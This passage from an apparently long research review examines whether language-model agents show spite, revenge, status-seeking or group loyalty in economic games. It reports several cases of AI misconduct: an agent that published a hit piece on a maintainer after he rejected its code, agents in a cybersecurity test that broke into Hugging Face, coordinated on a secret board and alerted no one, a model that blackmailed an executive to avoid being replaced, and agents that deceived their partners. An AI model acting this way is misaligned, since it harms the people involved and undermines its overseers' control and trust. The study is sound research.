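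If the models were taking revenge, agents that received more punishment in one round should have dealt out more in the next. The correlation between the two was close to zero for all six sizes, ranging from −0.13 to +0.12, so one accounted for at most about 2% of the variation in the other. This is a weak test, because punishment was anonymous and the prompt that asked agents whom to punish showed them only that round's contributions, not the punishment they had received. Even a vengeful agent would therefore not have known that it had been punished. The software also recorded a zero whenever it couldn't read an agent's answer, which would tend to hide a real correlation.

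The first round gives clearer evidence, because nobody had yet done anything to avenge. The 1.5B and 14B models already punished high contributors in that round, so revenge can't be the reason. Envy can't be either, since players who contribute more end the round with less money. General spite doesn't explain why the models singled out generous players. The models may have misunderstood the task, for example by matching larger contributions with larger punishments. The 7B model fits the pattern less well, because it punished low contributors in the first round but high contributors overall. The targets also changed when the researcher reworded the prompt, which is another reason to doubt that the models had a stable motive.

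### Retaliation that costs nothing

Agents do retaliate in other experiments from 2026. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), two agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played a game about competing firms. Each chose how much to produce, and its profit per unit was 15 minus the two firms' total output. If both produced 3.75, each earned about 28. If each maximised only its own profit, both ended up producing 5 and earning 25.

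The agents gradually learned to produce 3.75. The researchers then made one of them raise its quantity to 5.625, and the other answered by producing 5. When the first agent dropped to 2.5, the other went straight back to 3.75. Yao and colleagues describe this as retaliation followed by forgiveness, but most of the retaliation was ordinary self-interest. These are the profits from different replies to a quantity of 5.625:

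| Reply | Profit of the agent that replies | Profit of the agent that defected |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 (keep cooperating) | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| 4.69 (most profitable reply) | 22.0 | 26.4 |
| 5 (what the agent did) | 21.9 | 24.6 |

The agent earned more by producing 5 than it would have by continuing to cooperate. Compared with the most profitable reply, producing 5 lowered its own earnings by only about 0.1 and the other agent's by about 1.8. The agent may not have meant to punish, because selfish players would also settle on 5.

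The end of the game is a better test of revenge, since punishment in the last round can't change anyone's later behaviour. In one game, an agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in the second-to-last round. Its opponent replied in the last round with 5.25, the most profitable response to 4.5. A vengeful agent would have produced more, accepting a lower profit to hurt the other. The reply fits an agent that punishes only to deter, or one that doesn't punish at all. However, the researchers' instructions may have shaped this behaviour, since in a similar game from the same study they told the agent to punish opponents that exploited it.

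The prisoner's dilemma has the same problem when used to test for revenge, because a player that defects in response to defection also protects itself. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, had agents running on Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, play it for 30 rounds. Each intended move had a 10% chance of being reversed. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to "probe the opponent's strategy". The two agents then took turns retaliating, much like the tit-for-tat players described earlier. By round 20, each had decided that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end.

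A feud like this can happen without any wish for revenge. Both agents justified their moves by what they expected the other to do next, and if the other was going to defect, defecting was the best reply. Both still lost most of the gains from cooperation, so developers would want to prevent such feuds whatever the motive.

Some agents defect before anyone has wronged them. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, gave four older models written lessons from earlier games in which defection had usually been rewarded. In a later game where cooperation could have worked, one agent defected in the first round to avoid being the only cooperator. That motive is closer to the fear that makes people burn money than to spite. Agents with these lessons earned an average of 154 tokens, compared with 251 for agents that got neutral advice.

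### Can messages and apologies restore cooperation?

Messages helped Gemma's agents return to cooperation after both had defected. The chance that an agent cooperated in the next round was 9% without messages and 22% with them. An agent could explain that its defection was an accident or promise to cooperate in the next round, so its partner had less reason to keep retaliating.

But dishonest agents can use the same messages to exploit others. Tirapongprasert and colleagues instructed some agents to deceive, and those agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. In a four-player game about maintaining a shared resource, allowing messages raised the earnings of one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones from 3.8 to 7.1 points per round and lowered the benevolent agents' earnings from 2.1 to 1.4.

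Messages can also make punishment more wasteful. In a public goods game with punishment, Madmoun and Lahlou let agents send each other one word before choosing. Contributions rose from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell from 184 to 128 tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou say agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. When contributions were worth much more, messages raised them to 100% and earnings rose slightly.

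Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested apologies with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are the most recent models in any of the experiments covered here, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already released successors to theirs. The researchers told two copies of a model how they had just played a round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision, and then made its next move.

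When both copies had defected, GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised and then almost always cooperated. When only one had defected, it apologised and then cooperated at least 96% of the time, but its victim cooperated only 66% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 46% with Gemini. The victims that defected may have been taking revenge or protecting themselves. One Gemini agent warned that it would have to defect if its opponent kept defecting, which sounds more like deterrence than revenge.

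Claude's apologies predicted its next move fairly well. After defecting alone, it cooperated 73% of the time if it had apologised and 41% if it hadn't. Mistral's apologies were a poor guide, because it often apologised even when only the other copy had defected, and then cooperated just 20% of the time. When both copies had defected, it cooperated 49% of the time if it had apologised and 94% if it hadn't. Some models could therefore easily exploit an agent that forgave every apology, whether or not they meant to deceive it.

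In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take on some of the other agent's penalty. An agent that defected alone had a penalty of 0 and its victim had 10, so taking on 5 would leave them equal. The table covers 30 games per model in which one agent defected alone.

| Model | Games in which the offender paid | Average payment | Remaining gap in penalties | Both cooperated next, after payment |
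|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 0 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3% |

Both agents always cooperated in the two models whose payments came closest to making the two agents equal. Perhaps victims forgave once they were no longer far behind, as an envious or fair-minded player might. But each model played only against itself, so other differences between the models could explain the pattern. Claude's results are another reason for caution, because both of its copies cooperated more often after an apology without payment (56%) than after one with payment. To test whether compensation causes forgiveness, researchers would have to assign the payment amounts at random.

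### Do models want status?

There is much less evidence on status. In the last of its four questionnaires, *neuralFOMO* prompted models to treat another model as their sibling and choose which of the two was more supportive, more stubborn and so on. Most rated themselves more favourably than their sibling, especially Grok-3-mini, Qwen and DeepSeek. Grok called itself "the more dependable one". Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe this as narcissism.

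However, a model can have a high opinion of itself without wanting status. It might describe itself as reliable because its developer trained it to be reliable, or because much of the training text about it describes it that way. Gemini gave itself the lowest ratings of any model on this questionnaire, yet it gave the most hostile answers about models that outperformed it. If both questionnaires measured a desire for status, we would expect their results to agree more closely.

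The closest behaviour to approval seeking in deployed models is flattering users. Ufeoshi and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models often apologise superficially or abandon a stated position to satisfy a user. An assistant that gives up a correct answer because a user objects seems to put approval ahead of accuracy.

Flattery could come from a desire for approval, but training on human ratings could also produce it as a habit. Flattery is an odd way to seek rank, because it involves deferring to the user. A model that wanted admiration for its abilities might argue instead, or claim credit it hadn't earned.

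Researchers could better test whether models value status for its own sake by adapting the experiment by Charness and colleagues, in which students paid to raise their rank or sabotage others. They could offer a model a higher place on a leaderboard that has no effect on its rewards, training or selection, and measure how many points it gives up for that place. They could then let it give up points to lower the rank of the model just above it. None of the experiments described here did this, so they leave the question open.

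### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

One incident outside the laboratory looks more like revenge than anything in these games. In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the code. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him (Willison, 2026). The post complained that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and accused him of gatekeeping, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

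In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a post on his blog The Shamblog, Shambaugh used public records to show that the agent had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published its 1,100-word attack 8 hours into that period. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online, so, like some of the apologies in the prisoner's dilemma, this one was accompanied by little repair.

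The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's operator then came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but admitted to supervising the agent very little and often telling it to respond to comments without asking first. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI.

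Even if the agent acted alone, its instructions probably influenced it. Its personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." The file also included an instruction not to be an "asshole", and none to attack anyone. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. The operator had switched between models from several companies without saying which ones, so we can't attribute the attack to a particular model.

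The agent's motive is unclear too. Shambaugh thinks it was trying to shame him into accepting its code, which would make the attack a means to an end. It later apologised, attacked nobody else and went on submitting code to other projects, so there is little sign of a lasting grudge. But it could also have wanted to hurt him for rejecting it, or have been writing the kind of angry post that people often publish after a dispute online. To tell these explanations apart, someone would need to run the same agent again where an attack couldn't get its code accepted. The Shamblog records only the agent's public activity, and outsiders can't run that test without knowing which model wrote the post.

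## Do language-model agents favour their own group?

Language models can reproduce the group loyalty found in human writing. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models complete sentences such as "We are…". Nearly all the base models, which have only learned to predict text, favoured their own group and disparaged others. So did some models with further training. But these completions may only reflect how people usually finish such sentences. To find out whether agents act on group loyalty, researchers have adapted Tajfel's experiments with arbitrary groups.

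Chen (2026) did this in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* with about 4,400 small societies of agents, using fifteen OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models.

### Separating the label from the history

Most societies had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent saw a log of the points it had given and received, which also listed everyone's group.

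Each agent then made several separate decisions of the same kind. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave the insider minus the points it gave the outsider. The label effect is how much favouritism rises when agents with no history see the group names. The history effect is how much further it rises when they also see the log.

In one version of the task, agents had to give away all ten points. In the other, they could keep points for themselves, so they lost each point they gave away.

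| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costless | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

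When giving left Terra no worse off, it gave almost everything to the insider because of a meaningless label alone, so history could add little. When giving did leave Terra worse off, the label effect fell to 2.25 and history added 7.75. These add up to the maximum of 10, so Terra kept nothing for itself and gave the outsider nothing. In this second version, thirteen of the fifteen OpenAI models had a larger history effect than label effect, although rewording the instructions removed the history effect in some of the smaller models.

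Chen concludes that earlier experiments greatly overstated the effect of group labels, because having a model choose between two strangers with nothing at stake for itself encourages it to act out its group membership. Some direct evidence supports this explanation. Deleting the sentence that told GPT-4.1 mini it would "receive nothing either way" cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to 25%.

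But the label effect fell partly because agents that kept points for themselves had fewer to divide unequally. Without a history, agents in the costly version kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points on average, depending on the model. An agent that keeps 7 points can show at most 3 points of favouritism, even if it gives the outsider nothing. With a history, agents on most models kept less than 3 points, which left more room for favouritism. So some of the history effect comes from agents giving more away. Measuring the gap as a proportion of what agents gave away, much as Corr and colleagues did with people, would separate favouritism from generosity.

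Astra and Opus 5.5 showed almost no favouritism in either version. Astra split the points 5/5 in 590 of 592 replies. A developer who saw only this evidence might conclude that neither model tends to take sides.

### Copying the group, or repaying favours?

Chen then replaced the real histories with scripted ones. The table shows favouritism in the costly version after four of these scripts. Agents did not see group labels when they decided, but their histories showed who belonged to which group.

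| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Groups favoured themselves, but this insider was stingy and this outsider generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Favouritism almost vanished after an even-handed history, and it reversed in every model when the agent's own group had favoured the other side. An agent that valued its group for its own sake should have favoured it even when everyone else was fair. Astra had looked impartial, but it strongly favoured its own group after seeing a history of division. In its own societies, it had opened with an even split and so saw only even splits.

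An individual's record could also outweigh group membership. The last column covers the case where the insider had given the agent at most 2 points each time and the outsider at least 8. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, while the four smallest favoured the stingy insider.

Chen describes this as conformity to what agents have seen their group do. But agents may also be repaying favours, since an agent's own group has treated it well when each group favours itself, and badly when its group favours the other side. When offered a free move to a richer group, poor agents nearly always stayed, and some gave reasons such as "members have consistently reciprocated my support".

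Another of Chen's scripts helps to separate the two explanations by showing agents only their own past choices, which leaves them no record of favours to repay. Thirteen of the OpenAI models still favoured insiders, by between 4.5 and 8.2 points, so they seem to continue a pattern even when it comes only from their own choices. Astra favoured insiders by just 0.2 points in this script but by 5.0 points when it saw only what others had done, so we can't rule out repayment in its case.

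Whichever explanation is right, after a real history of division, agents on most models also favoured strangers who carried their own group's label. When Chen hid the labels and gave familiar agents new names, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. So agents took sides only when they had a label or a name they recognised.

### What betrayal does

If loyalty depends on how a group behaves, mistreatment by the group should end it. In another script, two members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the others went along. On 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, agents then gave much less even to group members who hadn't targeted them. They kept most of the points, 8 or 9 out of 10, rather than giving them to the other group. When agents could give up 3 points to switch groups, and a neutral group was available, at least 92% switched on 14 of the 15 models.

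Chen also compared ways to repair the damage. These are the results for Terra fifteen rounds after the betrayal ended:

| What happened after the betrayal | Favouritism towards the agent's own group |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| The attackers apologised | 6.1 |
| The attackers returned the points | 6.9 |
| The rest of the group reprimanded the attackers | 9.3 |

A reprimand worked best on 14 of the 15 models, as we would expect if agents were responding to the group's norms. But agents on the stronger models still gave the attackers almost nothing, which could be revenge or caution about dealing with them again. The experiment can't distinguish the two because agents could only withhold points, not give up their own points to destroy the attackers'.

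### When the other group is human

Wang and colleagues found that agents favoured their own group when the outsiders were other agents, but not when the outsiders were people, unless the agents doubted that the people were human. The experiment had 64 agents in two groups. In each decision, an agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others, where a larger share for one meant a smaller share for the other. The three sets of options differed in how much an outsider lost for each point an insider gained, and the agents treated outside agents and people differently in all three.

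Wang and colleagues think that agents learn a general group bias from human data, and separately learn a norm of fairness to people that limits it. If so, the norm protects people only when an agent recognises them as people, and online it often can't be sure whether it is dealing with a person or another agent. The agents kept no points themselves, so Chen's objection to choices in which the chooser gives up nothing applies here too. The bias might be much weaker if agents had to give something up to help an insider. The result is also not evidence of solidarity among AI systems, because agents were fairest when they believed that everyone on the other side was human.

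A different kind of experiment did find a preference for AI over people. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models with downloadable weights seven other participants who all gave the same wrong answer to a question with one right answer, then asked the models the question. The table shows how often models adopted the wrong answer.

| Who gave the wrong answer | Share of answers in which models followed |
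|---|---|
| Participants with no label | 13.3% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| People | 11.8% |
| The model's own colour group | 16.4% |
| The other colour group | 4.2% |

Models followed participants labelled as AI assistants more often than unlabelled ones. They followed participants labelled as people slightly less often than unlabelled ones, but that difference could be due to chance. By contrast, they followed members of an arbitrary colour group far less when it wasn't their own. As in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, models did not disfavour people the way they disfavoured other outsiders. Soffer and colleagues suggest this may be because models are trained to defer to people, or because they assume unlabelled participants are human anyway.

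Averaged over the different kinds of group, models followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.7% of the time. This rose to 21.4% when one outsider gave the right answer. In people, by contrast, a single dissenter usually makes it much easier to resist a wrong majority.

Asking models to reason step by step halved how often they followed an unlabelled majority, to 6.7%, and removed most of the group effects. This suggests that the behaviour is a shortcut models take when they answer quickly, rather than a goal they would reach by reasoning.

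### Loyalty against facts

In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) put loyalty and accuracy in conflict. They gave an agent a persona and a multiple-choice question, then showed it answers from two others, one with a similar persona and one with a different persona. The table gives the agent's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many academic subjects, when the two personas differed most in their similarity to the agent's own.

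| Model | Both others wrong | Only the dissimilar one right | Only the similar one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5% | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 49.8% | 86.1% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 became much more accurate when a persona similar to them gave the right answer, but little or no more accurate when a dissimilar one did. When the personas were almost equally similar to it, GPT-4o's accuracy was nearly the same whichever one was right (71.9% and 72.9%).

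The effect was also much smaller when agents heard from only one source. GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 38.3% of the time when it came from a similar persona and 30.8% when it came from a dissimilar one. So similarity seems to matter most when agents have to choose between sources that disagree.

Lei and colleagues interpret this as group loyalty overriding the truth, but their groups weren't arbitrary. In one example, the agent plays a software engineer, the similar persona is a data scientist who emphasises analytical thinking, and the dissimilar one is an artist who values intuition. An agent with no group loyalty might still trust the data scientist more on a technical question. The bias was strongest in the subjects where GPT-4o was least accurate by itself, which would also make sense if it looked for signs of expertise when unsure.

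An agent playing a character may also be imitating how that character would choose. Lei and colleagues reduced the bias substantially by telling agents to judge each answer on its correctness and ignore any similarity to the person giving it. This worked better than two more elaborate procedures. A bias that models can drop on request probably doesn't reflect a strong preference, although the models in this experiment are old and no longer among the best.

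### Do models prefer text written by models?

Agents may favour AI over people even when nobody tells them who is who. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had five models choose between products, scientific papers and films. For each item, the models saw one description written by a person and one written by a model, in both orders. Thirteen research assistants made similar choices without knowing who had written what. These are the results for descriptions written by GPT-4:

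| Type of item | Models chose the AI-written description | People chose the AI-written description |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

When the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, the gap was still large for products (66% against 29%) but disappeared for films. All five models are now out of date, and 13 people are too few to represent human taste.

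Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objects that the models may have been responding to style or quality. The models never saw a label, so they may favour the fluent, orderly prose that models tend to write. Human descriptions might also be less polished even when they contain the same information.

*Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) answers that professionals often write product descriptions and that academics put a lot of effort into abstracts. If AI-written text were better, the human judges should have preferred it as strongly as the AI models did. The reply accepts that style could explain the result, but argues that the harm to people would be the same. A seller who writes her own advertisement loses customers whether the buyer's AI agent is biased against people or only against their writing style.

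A later reanalysis makes the narrowest form of loyalty to one's own kind, a model favouring its own writing, look less likely. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested whether each of five models favoured its own writing more than we would expect from that writing's appeal to all five. The average difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, so the models seem to share a taste.

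According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found, by contrast, that models screening job applications preferred résumés they had written themselves to those written by people or other models. This held even when the study controlled for content quality, and the bias ranged from 68% to 88% across major models. Whether models favour their own writing may therefore depend on the task.

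Neither result establishes in-group favouritism as a drive, because the researchers varied the text. A better test would keep the text the same and change only the stated author. If a model chose a description more often when it was told that an AI system had written it, style couldn't be the reason.

### Is copying safer than a built-in drive?

An agent that copies its group is easier to correct than one that values its group for its own sake. Developers could give the first kind of agent a history of fair dealing, which almost eliminated favouritism in Chen's experiment.

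But copying makes an agent's behaviour depend on the agents around it. Terra and Astra both favoured their own group after a scripted history of division. In their own societies, Terra gave everything to insiders while Astra split evenly, largely because they had started differently. A few partisan agents might therefore be enough to make a group of Astra agents partisan too, but this would need to be tested in mixed societies.

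This kind of danger is also harder to detect before release. Testing a single agent with no history could reveal a built-in drive, but it would have found nothing wrong with Astra. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* by simulating 100 simple learning agents, some of which were more receptive to messages from their own group. Depending on how strong and common this bias was, the population split along group lines or into camps unrelated to group membership. Testing an agent alone could reveal its bias, but not which of these outcomes would follow.

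Agents that copy their group may also tolerate its misconduct. When a member of an agent's group was caught cheating in Chen's experiment, nearly all agents on most models gave up a point to disavow the cheater. If the rest of the group excused the cheating, the share that did so fell to 44% for GPT-4.1, 42% for GPT-4o and 8% for o3. A developer who uses agents to monitor each other would need them to disavow cheating even when the rest of the group excuses it.

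Something similar may have happened outside these games in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found one another on a secret message board and roughly 700 joined the attack. According to Gizmodo, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, found that agents justified their behaviour on the grounds that their peers were doing the same, and that none of them alerted OpenAI's researchers. The agents were also looking for ways to beat the test, which gave them a practical reason to cooperate, so conformity was probably only part of the cause.

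Copying is therefore safer than a built-in group drive when developers control what agents see, but it could be just as dangerous when agents mostly learn from each other. Results for Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that developers may not have to choose between the two. The model copied its group's generosity to outsiders (favouring them by 3.23 points) but hardly copied favouritism towards insiders (0.83 points). Chen describes this as a built-in reluctance to favour its own side. The experiment doesn't show what in training produced this reluctance, so other developers can't yet reproduce it on purpose.

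## Do the game results show drives, or imitation of people?

A model that gives up points to hurt another player may have a drive to make that player lose. At least four other explanations are possible, and what would make the model stop depends on which explanation is correct.

- The model may have a stable motive, such as spite or revenge. It should then act on that motive however researchers word the game, and do similar things in other settings.
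- It may be playing a role. If the prompt suggests a ruthless competitor, the model may write what such a character would do, and its choices should change when the character changes.
- It may be recalling published experiments. Its choices should then match people's most closely in famous games, and less closely in games that nobody has written about.
- Harm may be a sensible strategy, because it wins a contest or deters an attacker. The model should stop when harm no longer brings it anything.
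- It may have misread the payoffs. It should then make similar mistakes when nobody stands to lose, and fewer of them when it has to work out both players' payoffs first.

These explanations can overlap. For example, a model might recall that people punish unfair players and take on the role of such a person.

### Copying people and playing characters

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) found that models readily copy what they read about people. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, both now out of date, that people preferred one of two currencies of equal value. The models then favoured that currency, though less strongly when it meant accepting half as much money on average.

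In another experiment, the models read scientific papers about loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The more loss aversion a paper reported, the more the models showed, even when the paper described it as a bias. But the researchers prompted them to answer using only the paper, so the copying is less surprising.

A model could learn money burning from reports of experiments in the same way. However, Yechiam and Tarabeih put their reports in the prompt, so they didn't test whether models copy experiments that appeared only in the training data. Recall of experiments also can't explain why some models punish unfairness far more often than people do.

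Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that AI assistants are always playing a role. In their view, a language model first learns from human text to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A vengeful motive could therefore belong to the Assistant and appear in many conversations, or belong to another character that appears only in response to a particular prompt. They warn that a model that portrays the Assistant as mistreated might also portray it as resentful, which could lead to vengeful sabotage. They are unsure whether the model also has goals of its own, separate from the character's.

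An AI agent attacked the software maintainer Scott Shambaugh after he rejected its code, and its prompt may have led it to play a vengeful character. Slashdot quotes Shambaugh as saying that the agent's personality file "was primed for drama". If the file led to the attack, the same model with a different file might have accepted the rejection.

### Steering a model from inside

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly. They record this activity while the model processes text that shows a trait and text that doesn't, then compute the average difference between the two, called a vector. They add this vector to the model's activity while it does something else, which is called steering.

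Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used a vector to steer Qwen 2.5-7B, a small, older model, towards altruism. This affected what the model did as well as how it talked. In a dictator game with $100, its average gift rose from $15 to as much as $55, and it wrote more about kindness.

Steering the model toward forgiveness made its answers sound more forgiving in every game, according to another model that rated them, but its choices became less forgiving in several games, including one with costly punishment. In a game where its partner had already betrayed its trust, the model wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent only about $30 out of $100. A developer who judged the model by its explanations would have thought the steering had worked.

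Sun and Zhang also found partly separate vectors for how altruistic the model is and how altruistic it expects others to be. Researchers could use the expectation vectors to test whether a model burns money out of spite or fear. If it stopped when they made it expect kinder treatment, fear would be the better explanation.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) derived vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, an early version of the model played a company's AI assistant and learned that an executive was overseeing its replacement and having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him 22% of the time. Steering towards desperation raised this to 72%, and steering towards calm lowered it to 0%.

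The assistant uses blackmail here as a means of saving itself. Mild steering towards anger increased blackmail, but strong steering produced something closer to revenge. The assistant revealed the affair to the whole company, which lost it its leverage, and wrote "Let him BURN" in one message. However, strong steering away from calm often led to the same disclosure, so the assistant may have been planning badly rather than seeking revenge.

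These vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the same vectors respond to any character's emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting internal mood, although a model can look back at earlier parts of a conversation. They also found that training the model to be an assistant made its "spiteful" vector less active.

### Does induced pain lead to spite?

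Any strong interference might make a model behave oddly, so Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) compared a vector for pain with random vectors of the same strength in *The Pain Axis*. They first fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models to stop them from automatically denying that they could feel pain, then had them choose between two buttons. The table shows how often the 32B model chose the first option. Deleting the model's weights, which are its parameters, would destroy it.

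| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete its own weights, or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Send a false answer, or an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

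The pain vector had a much larger effect than random interference. In a further check on four similar choices, at most 5 of 100 random vectors matched its effect on any one choice. The effect mostly disappeared at half the steering strength.

But these choices don't look like spite or revenge, because the model chose to delete itself as often as it chose to delete the user's photos. When Tagliabue and colleagues asked the model which button would be better to press and which would be worse, it named the harmful button for both on 52% of prompts. It never named the harmful button as better and the harmless one as worse. So steering drew the model towards the harmful option, but the results don't show that it wanted harm.

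The results without steering are more direct evidence about revenge. Tagliabue and colleagues offered the model the photo-deleting button after conversations in which the user had insulted, manipulated or dismissed it. The model never pressed the button in 560 choices. But deleting family photos is extreme, so the model might still have taken a milder form of revenge.

### How far does narrow training spread?

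Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, fine-tuned seven older models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to answer personality questionnaires as an extremely Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic person would. The Machiavellian training set had only 36 items. These are the models' average scores, from 1 to 5, on a questionnaire that shared no items with the training:

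| Training | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellian | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissistic | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathic | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |

Each kind of training raised all three traits. Training for narcissism even raised psychopathy (by 1.20 points) more than narcissism (by 1.04). The models seem to have learned to play a generally nasty character rather than one with a single bad trait.

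The training also changed more than questionnaire answers. In moral dilemmas where the harm had no good justification, models endorsed it 54% of the time after Machiavellian training, compared with 22% without the training. Models trained on all three sets lied for their own gain more often (1.44 times in three trials, compared with 1.03), but they told the truth to help someone almost as often as before (2.31 times, compared with 2.41).

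The models were answering hypothetical questions, so they may just have stayed in character. The experiment shows that a little training can give a model an antisocial role, but not that the role would lead it to accept a loss to get revenge.

### Do models act on the preferences they state?

If a model's choices between outcomes reveal a motive, that motive should also affect its behavior in other tasks. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found only partial support for this in five leading models. The models gave donation advice in line with their stated preferences, and refused more often when asked about recipients they preferred less. But the preferences had mixed effects on how accurately the models answered questions, and no detectable effect on complex agentic tasks.

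In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models rank outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. The models then wrote essays and other texts for an imagined competition. In the main experiment, the prompt said that a sponsor would fund one of these outcomes if the model's text won. Other language models judged pairs of texts without knowing how the prompts differed.

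| Difference between the prompts | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Plea to perform well, or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

Adding two words about the model's role improved its work more than promising an outcome it had ranked highly. Outcomes still mattered, because models wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful. Even so, a model that destroys a rival's points in a game might make no effort to harm rivals outside the game.

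Abels and colleagues found a similar gap within games. They estimated models' preferences from separate questions and used them to predict choices in the last round, when the models had no later rounds to plan for. The predictions allowed for imperfect decisions but were still often wrong, most consistently about how much the models would earn for themselves.

### A test with eight conditions

Researchers could separate these explanations by repeatedly giving a model the same decision, whether to give up 1 point to destroy 5 of another player's. They would vary three things, which makes eight conditions:

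- The model has 60 points and the other player 40, or the reverse.
- The model has just lost 5 points, either because the other player destroyed them or because of a random draw.
- The game ends after this decision and the other player never learns of it, or the other player learns of it and there is a 99% chance of another round. *The Memory Curse* (2026) gave agents the same odds of continuing.

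In the one-off conditions, burning can't change who finishes ahead, so a model that only wants to win has no reason to do it. If the other player also can't burn, neither does a model that fears attack. The motives then predict different patterns:

| Motive | When the model burns |
|---|---|
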